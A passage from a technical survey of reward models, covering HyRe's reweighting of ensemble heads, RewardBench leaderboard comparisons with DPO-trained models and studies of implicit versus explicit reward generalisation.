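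As labels accumulate, the weight concentrates on the heads with the lowest error rate, provided that the examples are independent draws from the target distribution. This takes many examples if two heads have similar accuracy. If head A is right on 80% of pairs and head B on 70%, the expected gap after five examples is half an error, which gives a weight ratio of only 1.65. After 50 examples, the expected gap is five errors and the ratio is 148. With five examples and independent errors, A makes fewer errors than B only about half the time, and B makes fewer than A 23% of the time. Using only the head with the fewest errors would often mean using the wrong one, which is a good reason to spread the weight across heads.

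A weighted mixture of heads can outperform the best single head. Oracle weighting, which uses the test labels to find the best weights, did so for all three reward models that Lee and colleagues adapted. Given unlimited examples, however, HyRe's weights would normally converge on the best single head rather than the best mixture.

### Counting errors instead of using log loss

If the heads are weighted using log loss, the loss that reward models train on, a single bad label can outweigh all the others because log loss has no upper limit.

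Suppose a user labels five pairs and clicks the wrong response in one of them. Head A ranks all five according to the user's real preferences. It scores the clicked response 3 points higher than the other on the four correctly labelled pairs and 6 points lower on the mislabelled one. Head B is little better than a guess. Its two scores differ by only 0.5 on each pair, and it matches three labels, including the mistaken one.

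| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors against the labels | 1 | 2 |
| Weight from counting errors | 73% | 27% |
| Total log loss | 6.20 | 3.37 |
| Weight from log loss | 6% | 94% |

Almost all of head A's log loss comes from the mislabelled pair. When HyRe counts errors, one pair can change the ratio of two heads' weights by a factor of at most 2.72. However, counting errors discards information about confidence, so a head that ranks five pairs correctly by a narrow margin gets the same weight as one that ranks them correctly by a wide margin. On three parts of RewardBench, Lee and colleagues found that counting errors gave higher accuracy than log loss with five or ten examples.

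Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, adapted HyRe to use the average log loss instead of the total. Averaging limits the damage. In the example above, head A would keep 36% of the weight. But the weights no longer become more concentrated as labels accumulate, because a head's average loss is about the same on 50 pairs as on five. The result also depends on whether the labels arrive together or in batches, so the coherence argument no longer applies.

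### Temperature, number of heads and choice of examples

A temperature τ, which divides the number of errors before the exponential is taken, controls how sharply the weights respond to errors. HyRe's standard setting is τ = 1. In the three-head example, τ = 0.1 gives nearly all the weight to head A. At τ = 5, the weights are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23, and the weighted sum is −0.10, so the model ranks the new pair wrongly again.

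Lee and colleagues compared temperatures on a 2-billion-parameter reward model with 100 heads, averaging accuracy over parts of RewardBench. (The paper gives 10 parts in one place and 21 in another.) The second column in the table below is the value of p that makes ordinary Bayes produce the same weights.

| Temperature | Implied label reliability | Accuracy, 1 example | Accuracy, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
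| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 92.85 | 93.09 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 92.79 | 93.54 |
| 1 | 73% | 92.73 | 93.72 |
| 2 | 62% | 92.56 | 93.50 |
| 5 | 55% | 92.58 | 93.24 |
| 10 | 52% | 92.40 | 92.85 |

At low temperatures, extra examples add little because the weights concentrate on one head too early, while at high temperatures the weights stay close to equal. With 20 examples, τ = 1 works best, but 0.5 and 2 are within about 0.2 points of it and the margins of error are about 0.3, so the choice of temperature matters little within this range. The comparison used RewardBench itself, so it also can't show that τ = 1 is best for other users or tasks.

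To test the number of heads, the researchers drew random subsets of the 100 without retraining.

| Heads | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, 20 examples | Gain from reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.94 | 90.89 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 91.13 | 92.08 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 92.20 | 93.03 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 92.33 | 93.41 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 92.40 | 93.67 | 1.27 |

With 20 adaptation examples, going from 5 heads to 25 adds 2.1 points, and going from 25 to 100 adds only 0.6. Most of the improvement up to 25 heads also appears without adaptation examples, so it comes from averaging more heads. Reweighting adds about one point for each number of heads.

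Many heads still contribute after adaptation. Lee and colleagues measure this with the exponential of the weights' entropy, which is 1 if one head has all the weight and 100 if all heads have equal weight. After 20 examples it averages 43. It is lower on parts of the benchmark where the heads disagree more.

The choice of examples could matter because some pairs carry no information. If all the heads rank a pair the same way, its label adds an error to every head or to none, and the weights don't change. When a developer has many unlabelled pairs and can ask for only a few labels, there are several ways to choose:

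- Random selection ignores the heads' predictions.
- Entropy selection picks the pair on which the weighted ensemble is least certain, with a predicted probability closest to 50%.
- BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) picks a pair on which the ensemble is uncertain but individual heads are confident, and so disagree with each other.

If two equally weighted heads predict 100% and 0% for one pair and both predict 50% for another, the ensemble's entropy is the same for both pairs, but BALD gives a higher score to the pair on which the heads disagree.

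In a separate RewardBench experiment starting from 84.4% accuracy, random selection reached 85.3% after one label, while the two active selection methods, entropy and BALD, stayed at about 84.3%. After 20 labels, both active methods reached 88.6% and random selection reached 88.0%. After 40, entropy reached 89.8%, BALD 89.0% and random selection 88.8%. So a developer can use whatever labels a user has already provided and lose little accuracy. Active selection also has a theoretical drawback, because the chosen examples are no longer independent draws from the target distribution.

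The exponential rule itself seems to help. Lee and colleagues compared it with other ways of combining the same kind of ensemble, including majority voting (83.7%) and convex optimisation of the weights (84.5% with 40 examples). HyRe scored 85.7% with five examples and 87.7% with 40. One likely reason is that 40 labels are too few to fit 100 weights freely, whereas HyRe sets each weight from a single error count.

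### What reweighting can't fix

If all the heads compute the same function, every weighting gives the same scores. Luo and colleagues may have had this problem when they trained HyRe-style heads on a 2-billion-parameter reward model. After they adapted the ensemble to 15 examples per RewardBench category, its accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 73.3% for a single head. The ensemble's accuracy was identical to three decimal places across 20 different draws of the examples.

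They then replaced the trained heads with directions from principal component analysis. For each training pair, they subtracted the backbone's internal state for the rejected response from its state for the chosen one. They used the main axes along which these differences vary as heads, with no further training. The same weighting rule then reached 81.4%. Even heads with random parameters reached 78.7%.

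Luo and colleagues conclude that the trained heads lacked diversity. Weighting them by average log loss may also have contributed. Heads that fit the same data have similar average losses, so their weights stay almost equal whatever the examples are. If one head's average loss is 0.45 and another's is 0.50, their weights differ by only 5%. This combination of heads and rule had almost no effect, but the result doesn't show how well counting errors would have worked.

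Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, change how the heads learn. Lee and colleagues' training loss requires each head to fit every pair. MiCRo instead treats the labels as coming from a mixture of groups with different preferences, and minimises

loss = −log Σ_k w_k(x) σ( r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected) )

The weights w_k(x) depend on the prompt. A pair has a low loss if the heads with most of the weight rank it correctly, so the other heads can specialise on other pairs. The test used HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A single-head model averaged 76.3% accuracy across the five attributes. HyRe with its usual heads scored 73.3%, even with 16 labelled examples for each attribute. Applying HyRe's update to MiCRo's heads raised the score to 78.8%. Together with Luo and colleagues' results, this suggests that the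 choice of heads matters at least as much as the rule for weighting them.

Diverse heads can still all rank a pair wrongly, and HyRe cannot then correct the ranking. Its weights are never negative and sum to one, so the weighted lead on any pair lies between the lowest and highest leads that the heads give. If heads A, B and C put the preferred response behind by 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4, no such weighting can put it ahead, though one with negative weights could. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, by Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, uses a small set of reliable labels to fit signed weights, which can keep a reward signal, ignore it or invert it. This extra freedom probably makes it easier to overfit a handful of examples.

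Lee and colleagues also tried HyRe on WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. On four of the datasets, reweighting did essentially nothing:

| Dataset | Task | Equal weights | HyRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Detecting toxic comments | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Amazon | Predicting review ratings | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| FMoW | Classifying satellite images | 32.8 | 32.8 |
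| iWildCam | Identifying animals in photographs | 30.9 | 31.0 |

The datasets use different measures, so the rows are not comparable. On a fifth dataset, Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, HyRe raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%. This gain is uncertain because the reported spreads were 3.4 and 5.3 points.

The paper offers two explanations for the null results. The test data may require behaviour that no combination of the heads provides. Alternatively, as far as the heads are concerned, these shifts may resemble ordinary training data and leave little useful disagreement between them to resolve. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, but more labels would not help under either one.

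### Weights that depend on the prompt

HyRe uses the same weights for every prompt from a given user or task. This is a poor fit for someone who wants short answers to factual questions and long explanations of code. The developer could give each kind of request its own adaptation examples, but would then need to know in advance how to divide the requests.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that reweights its 19 heads for each prompt. Each head predicts a rating for one quality, such as helpfulness, correctness, safety or code style. The heads learn from numerical ratings in eight datasets, not from preference pairs. A separate gating network takes the backbone's internal state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The safety head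 should count heavily for a prompt that could lead to a dangerous answer, and less for a mathematics problem, where helpfulness matters more.

Most of the 19 ratings rise with answer length, and non-negative weights can't cancel this. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each rating, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted rating no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset. They then freeze the backbone and the heads and train only the gating network, using the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets.

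Because of its gating network, ArmoRM has no single scoring rule for all prompts, according to the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models. But the weights depend only on the prompt, so two users who type the same question get the same ranking of answers, even if one wants a sentence and the other wants a page. HyRe can give these users different rankings, but unlike ArmoRM, it needs labels from each of them after training.

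Some later methods, such as MiCRo, combine the two approaches. After training its heads, MiCRo uses 50 labelled examples per attribute to tune a network that sets the heads' weights from the prompt and a description of what the user wants. For each example, it multiplies each head's current weight by exp(−L/τ), where L is the head's log loss on that example, then rescales the weights and trains the network to predict them. The network can then set weights for a new request without labels from that user. MiCRo scored 78.3% on HelpSteer2, close to the 78.8% achieved by applying HyRe's update to the same heads using labels from the test set.

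*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. A small network learns from held-out data to predict which members of an ensemble are reliable at a given step. A second adjustment, which needs no labels, moves weight towards the members that give lower scores. This is meant to correct a bias, because a scorer trained on labels from a strong language model overestimates how often a weaker one will finish the problem correctly.

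## Leaderboard results beside DPO-trained models

Lee and colleagues compare HyRe with DPO-trained models in a table of RewardBench scores. A 2-billion-parameter reward model adapted with HyRe, using ten examples from each subset, scores 89.7. Tülu 2 DPO 70B, which has 35 times as many parameters, scores 79.1. The smaller model already had most of this lead before any reweighting.

The full table has five models scored by DPO's implicit reward:

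| DPO-trained model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 79.9 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 79.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 77.6 |
| Llama 3 Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 77.2 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 76.7 |

It also includes three public reward models that Lee and colleagues adapted. GRM-Gemma-2B and GRM-Gemma2-2B are built on two generations of Google's small Gemma model. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, from Skywork AI, is built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

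| Reward model | Unadapted | Uniform ensemble | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | Oracle weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| Skywork 8B | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

"Unadapted" means the reward model as its developers released it, with a single head. The other columns use the 100 heads that Lee and colleagues attached and trained. Example counts are per subset.

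### How much of the gap comes from reweighting

Adapted with HyRe on ten examples, GRM-Gemma2-2B leads Tülu 2 DPO 70B by 10.6 points. Without adaptation, it already leads by 9.3. Replacing its single head with 100 equally weighted heads lowers its score by 1.3 points, and reweighting those heads raises it by 2.6. HyRe therefore adds a net 1.3 points, about an eighth of the lead.

The Skywork model leads Tülu 2 DPO 70B by 14.9 points before adaptation and by 15.9 after ten examples. Even GRM-Gemma-2B, the weakest of the three, leads the best DPO-trained model by 4.6 points before adaptation. With ten examples per subset, GRM-Gemma-2B reaches 87.2, still below its successor's unadapted score, so switching to the newer model would have helped its users more than collecting labels.

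Using a single example per subset lowered GRM-Gemma2-2B's score from 87.1 to 86.5. With so few labels, one unrepresentative pair can shift weight towards the wrong heads.

The table is mostly evidence that these explicit reward models outscore these DPO implicit rewards, and it is much weaker evidence about reweighting. The chat models GPT-4 (the August 2024 version) and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are only prompted to say which answer is better, also score above all five DPO-trained models, at 86.7 and 84.2.

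### Recomputing the overall scores

In the DPO rows and the unadapted GRM rows, the overall score is the unweighted mean of the four category scores and excludes the older preference datasets. For example, Tülu 2 DPO 70B's four scores average 79.15, and the table lists its overall score as 79.1.

The HyRe rows don't follow this rule. Their printed overall scores are 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than the means of their category scores, and the reason is unclear. Weighting each category by its number of pairs doesn't reproduce the printed scores, since it gives 90.7 for GRM-Gemma2-2B with ten examples, which is one point too high.

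The unadapted Skywork row has the same problem, since its category scores average 93.2, not 94.0. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) both give the leaderboard score as 93.1.

Applying the plain mean to every row gives:

| Reward model | Unadapted | Uniform ensemble | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples |
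|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Skywork 8B | 93.2 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

This matters most for GRM-Gemma2-2B, which was the best reward model of its size in the comparison. Lee and colleagues state that HyRe improves on the best models at both the 2-billion and 8-billion parameter scales with one to five examples per subset. Even on the printed scores, the adapted 2-billion model is 1.9 points below its unadapted version with one example, and the claim depends on a 0.1-point lead with five. If every pair counted equally, 0.1 points would be about three pairs out of 2,985. On the plain mean, the adapted model is 0.7 points behind with five examples and gets ahead only with ten, by 0.9 points.

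The claim holds for the Skywork model. Its unadapted and adapted scores are too high by similar amounts, so ten examples raise the score by about one point on either calculation, and one example raises it by 0.2. GRM-Gemma-2B also improves by 1.4 points on the plain mean with five examples, though it started from a much lower score.

All of these gains are small relative to the noise. If we treat the pairs as independent draws, an overall score near 88 has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Comparing two versions of one model on the same pairs is more precise, but the table gives no margins of error. Explicit reward models lead the DPO-trained ones by far more than sampling noise could explain, and recomputing the averages hardly changes that lead. GRM-Gemma2-2B with ten examples still leads Tülu 2 DPO 70B by 10.1 points.

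### Labels from the test subsets

The adapted models had information that the DPO-trained models did not. HyRe used ten labeled examples from each of the 23 subsets in RewardBench's four categories, for a total of 230 labels, or nearly 8% of the benchmark. It also fits separate weights to each subset, so using it requires knowing which subset a pair comes from.

That knowledge helps a lot in the Safety category, where the right response is to help in the XSTest Should Respond subset and to refuse in the others. A few labels from a subset show which response is right there, so the weights can favour heads that prefer refusals in one subset and heads that prefer helpful answers in another, even if no head can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. A DPO-trained model has to infer the right response from each prompt.

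Lee and colleagues found that the weights can be specific to the subset used for adaptation. Adapting to the mathematics subset gave 99.7% accuracy on mathematics pairs, while adapting to XSTest Should Respond gave only 72.6% on the same pairs. However, adapting to an equal mixture of examples from the two subsets gave 98.5% on mathematics and 87.2% on XSTest, close to the 88.3% from adapting to XSTest alone. A single set of weights for the whole benchmark might therefore keep much of the gain. The main table doesn't include results for a single set of weights, which would be fairer to compare with a DPO-trained model.

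The paper does give labels to one kind of competitor. It put examples from two subsets into the prompt of GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, and compared the results with HyRe on the Skywork model:

| Subset | Scorer | No examples | 10 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | GPT-4o-mini | 44.4 | 64.7 | 20.3 |
| Do Not Answer | HyRe | 58.6 | 71.3 | 12.7 |
| Refusals | GPT-4o-mini | 79.4 | 82.2 | 2.8 |
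| Refusals | HyRe | 88.9 | 95.2 | 6.3 |

HyRe is more accurate in every comparison, but it starts 9 to 14 points ahead. On Do Not Answer, a set of questions that a language model should decline, GPT-4o-mini gained more from the same number of labels than HyRe did. So part of HyRe's advantage here again comes from the quality of its underlying reward model. No DPO-trained model in this comparison received the labels, for instance through brief training on them.

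### Other differences between the models

The DPO-trained models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers built them to hold conversations. The reward models are specialised for scoring and trained on different data. Any of these differences could produce a gap in leaderboard results.

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference in scores, since the larger models score lower. Among the DPO-trained models, going from 13 to 70 billion parameters in the Tülu 2 series adds only 2.4 points, and the 12-billion-parameter StableLM scores higher than both. A newer base model doesn't obviously help either, since the Llama 3 version of Tülu 2 DPO 70B scores 1.9 points lower than the original, which started from Llama 2.

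Training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Liu and colleagues trained new reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million carefully filtered preference pairs. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 96.4 on RewardBench, compared with 93.1 for the older Skywork model of the same size and family. On RewardBench 2 the difference is much larger, 84.1 against 71.8. If better data can raise one kind of scorer by 12 points, a 9-point gap between models trained on different data can't be attributed to the scoring method without [comparisons that hold the data and the base model fixed].

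The benchmark slightly favours one of the DPO-trained models, Tülu 2 DPO 70B, which wrote the chosen response in 95 of the 358 Chat pairs. Training usually makes a model more likely than the reference model to produce answers in its own style, so its implicit reward will tend to be high for these responses. Malik and colleagues found a similar but slight tendency in explicit reward models, which rank text from their own base model higher than other reward models do.

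Leaving out the older preference datasets also helps the DPO-trained models. Among the 20 best open models that Lambert and colleagues listed in 2024, those scored by implicit reward got between 48.4 and 55.7 on these datasets, which is close to guessing, while the trained reward models got between 71.4 and 75.3. Some of that difference may be because several of the datasets have public training portions that reward model developers could have used. This is one reason the benchmark gave the older datasets only half weight.

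Some reward models were also trained on parts of RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, the benchmark's lead author, compared its prompts with Skywork's first preference dataset in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. He lists 673 prompts that match by at least seven consecutive words, 233 of them in the mathematics subset. He considers the overlap accidental. The matching prompts came from a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B, and he thinks Meta probably trained that model on some of them.

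Skywork then removed the matching samples and released version 0.2, which Lee and colleagues adapted. This version still scores 93.1, so the matches can't account for much of its 14-point lead over the DPO-trained models. But a filter that looks for shared runs of words misses paraphrases, as Zhilin Wang points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025).

### Newer reward models and RewardBench 2

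HyRe's best scores no longer stand out. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives leaderboard ranks as of September 2025, when the unadapted Skywork 8B model was 11th and GRM-Gemma2-2B was 40th. Newer models of similar or smaller size now match or beat the adapted ones without any labels from the benchmark. All the scores below are from Liu and colleagues:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
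|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B v0.2 (adapted by Lee and colleagues) | 93.1 | 71.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B, 40M | 97.8 | 86.5 |

The Llama 1B model scores slightly higher than the 89.7 reported for GRM-Gemma2-2B with ten examples per subset. The 40M model, which was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, beats even the oracle weighting of the older Skywork model's heads. HyRe could in principle improve these newer models too, but the paper doesn't test it on them or on RewardBench 2.

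There are reasons to doubt the very top scores. Skywork did not release the new training data, so outsiders can't check it for overlap. Zhilin Wang tested for overfitting indirectly, using 154 knowledge questions from another benchmark, JudgeBench. The prompts end with an odd instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect which answer is correct. The 40M model's accuracy fell by 13.6 points, from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. It then did worse than the version without the extra data. The test covers one small part of one benchmark, but it makes 84.1 a safer figure than 86.5 for the best of these models on RewardBench 2.

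A high score on the first RewardBench is also weak evidence of general accuracy. The smallest model in the new Skywork series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 85.2 on it, almost 8 points below the older 8B model. But the small model has the higher average over seven benchmarks, including both versions of RewardBench, at 70.9 compared with 69.1. Liu and colleagues found no consistent improvement on other benchmarks as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90. All of HyRe's gains in the table fall within that range.

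The first leaderboard is now frozen, but papers still report scores on it. In February 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* reported 93.6 for its Bayesian reward model, half a point above the older Skywork model. This margin is close to HyRe's gain on the Skywork model with five examples per subset, but it comes from a change in training rather than from test labels.

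RewardBench 2 is the more informative comparison for current models, but the list of top models published by Malik and colleagues includes no DPO implicit rewards. It does include Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO-RM-RB2, which scored 68.7, but this is an explicit reward model trained from a DPO-trained language model. Starting from the same language model before DPO gave 68.2, so the DPO stage made little difference to the resulting reward model.

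*Skill-RM*, a June 2026 paper on judges built from language models, compares three kinds of scorer on RewardBench 2: reward models that output a single number, models that write out their reasoning before judging, and systems that follow written criteria. It doesn't include a DPO-trained model either. The best single-number reward model in its comparison is still Skywork's Llama 8B from 2025, which scores 84.1, ahead of a 32-billion-parameter system that uses written criteria and scores 82.3. The evidence that DPO implicit rewards trail on leaderboards therefore rests on models from 2023 and 2024, and it is unknown how a recent DPO-trained model would score.

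## Controlled comparisons of DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models

To isolate the effect of the scoring method, some researchers train an explicit reward model and a DPO model from the same language model on the same preference pairs, then test both on new pairs. Other studies compare many finished models on the same test, which covers more models but doesn't control for differences in their training data.

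### Ranking by likelihood

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured the ranking accuracy of preference-trained models, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Unlike the implicit reward, ranking accuracy does not compare these probabilities with the reference model's.

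DPO's implicit reward and the trained model's log-probabilities can rank the same pair differently. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40, and training moves these to −55 and −45. The log-ratios are +5 and −5, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the trained model is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

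Most of the models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. The table gives results on AlpacaFarm, in percent:

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Adjusted for length | Idealised | Idealised, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42 | 54 | 99 | 98 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42 | 53 | 99 | 97 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40 | 54 | 93 | 73 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40 | 53 | 99 | 97 |

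Chosen responses are usually longer and so less probable, which helps explain why the figures in the first column are below 50%. Adjusting for length raises them to only slightly above 50%. Llama 2 7B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, does no better than the DPO-trained models, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

Idealised ranking accuracy is what a model would achieve if training reached the exact optimum and the labels gave the true share of people who prefer each response. If a share α prefers the chosen response, the ideal model π* satisfies

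π*(chosen) / π*(rejected) = π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) × ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

The ideal model ranks the pair correctly if the right-hand side is above 1. Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response, and 80% of people prefer the chosen one, so α/(1 − α) is 4. With β at 1, the ideal model is still 250 times as likely to write the rejected response. With β at 0.1, the factor of 4 becomes 4^10, or about a million, and the ideal model is about 1,000 times as likely to write the chosen one. Because the result depends on β, Chen, Malladi and colleagues calculated it for a range of values, and the table shows the medians. The real models score 19 to 59 points below these medians.

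The DPO loss explains much of this shortfall. Let c be the log of the factor by which the reference model favours the rejected response. The paper proves that the trained model ranks the pair correctly by likelihood only if the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). With β at 0.1, the thresholds are:

| c | How many times likelier the reference model makes the rejected response | Loss needed to reverse the order |
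|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 10^13 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 5 × 10^21 | 0.0067 |

Training starts with a loss of 0.69 on every pair because the model is then identical to the reference model. A loss below 0.69 means that the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. When c is 50, the implicit reward must predict the label with 99.3% confidence before the order of the likelihoods reverses. By then, DPO's weight on the pair has fallen below 1% of its maximum, so further progress is slow. A c of 50 isn't unusual for long texts, since an average difference of 0.1 per token over 500 tokens is enough to produce it.

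The researchers trained three language models with DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. For one of them, Pythia 2.8B, they checked 1,000 of the training pairs. At the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected the model's ranking of fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Meanwhile, the margin by which the implicit reward favoured the chosen response kept growing on most pairs.

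So a model can have low ranking accuracy even when its implicit reward is accurate. Chen, Malladi and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because it is based on the probabilities the model uses to generate answers. But their study includes no explicit reward models, so it can't show whether implicit or explicit rewards are better at ranking pairs.

### Matched training runs

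Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made that comparison directly. They started from three language models and trained both kinds of scorer on each of three datasets: UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, which people labelled. They tested every scorer on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The figures are mean accuracies over three runs:

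| Base model | Training data | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
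| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

The two kinds of scorer are about equally accurate on the dataset they trained on, averaging 76.7% and 76.6%. On the other datasets, the explicit model is more accurate in every comparison, averaging 66.3% against 63.5%. Across all five of the paper's experimental settings, the implicit reward trails by 3% on average and 7% at most. Accuracy falls much more than that for both scorers when they move to a new dataset, by about 10 points for the explicit models and 13 for the implicit rewards.

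The other two settings used Gemma 2B and changed only the prompts or only the responses between training and testing. In the first, the researchers trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same annotators. In the second, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 8B models write new answers, which GPT-4 labelled. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both settings.

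With Gemma 2B, the implicit reward beats the explicit model on 4 of the 15 combinations of training dataset and new test dataset, though never by more than 1.3 points. The DPO models trained for two passes over the data, and the explicit models trained for one pass at a higher learning rate. These settings were the best for each method in a search on UltraFeedback, so the comparison seems fair.

Lin and colleagues also tested the Gemma 2B scorers on RewardBench, which gives a version of the leaderboard comparison with the data and base model held fixed:

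| Training data | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 60.1 | 56.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 61.6 | 68.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.8 | 69.4 |

The explicit model leads by 6 to 7 points with two of the training datasets and trails by 4 with the third. The leaderboard gap of 9 to 15 points between DPO-trained models and the reward models adapted with HyRe is larger than any of these differences. Some of that gap therefore probably comes from better training data, although a comparison on one small model isn't enough to determine how much.

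A month later, results on a different benchmark favoured the implicit reward. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used a single strong language model, GPT-4o, to write most of the responses, so that a scorer can't rely on recognising the stronger writer. Some pairs differ by a single word. In one example, the correct response states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". An explicit reward model gave the correct response 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

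On this benchmark, DPO-trained models outscored explicit reward models trained on the same preference data. This may be because the implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token, so one badly chosen word can change the total directly. An explicit model has to represent that mistake in its final internal state. Liu, Yao and colleagues don't establish this mechanism, but it fits later work on how the two kinds of scorer learn.

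### Why near-identical models generalise differently

The two scorers can share a language model, training pairs and loss, and differ only in how they turn the network's output into a score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied why this small difference matters in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

One popular explanation is that DPO gives the model a harder task. An explicit reward model only has to recognise a good answer, while a DPO-trained model also has to learn to write one. For many problems, such as difficult mathematics, checking a solution is easier than finding one.

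Razin and colleagues reject this explanation, because a model's implicit reward can rank correct answers above wrong ones even if the model almost never writes correct answers. Suppose the reference model writes a correct solution once in a billion attempts, and the implicit reward must score every correct solution at least δ = 1 above every wrong one. They prove that the probability of a correct solution need not rise by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so the trained model might still succeed only once in about 45,000 attempts.

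An experiment confirmed this with a puzzle about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. It is easy to check but hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, a DPO model with 1 billion parameters ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly by implicit reward, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. The DPO model never produced a correct route when asked to write one.

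Their own explanation concerns what each scorer learns from a training pair. To make the mathematics manageable, they assume that training changes only the final layer and leaves the network's internal states fixed. For an explicit model, one training step then changes the score of a new response by an amount proportional to

h(new) · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) )

Here h is the network's internal state after it has read the prompt and response, and the dot is the inner product, which is larger when two states point in similar directions. The score rises if the new response's state is more like the chosen response's state than the rejected one's. The words of a response affect the score only through these states, which tend to reflect meaning.

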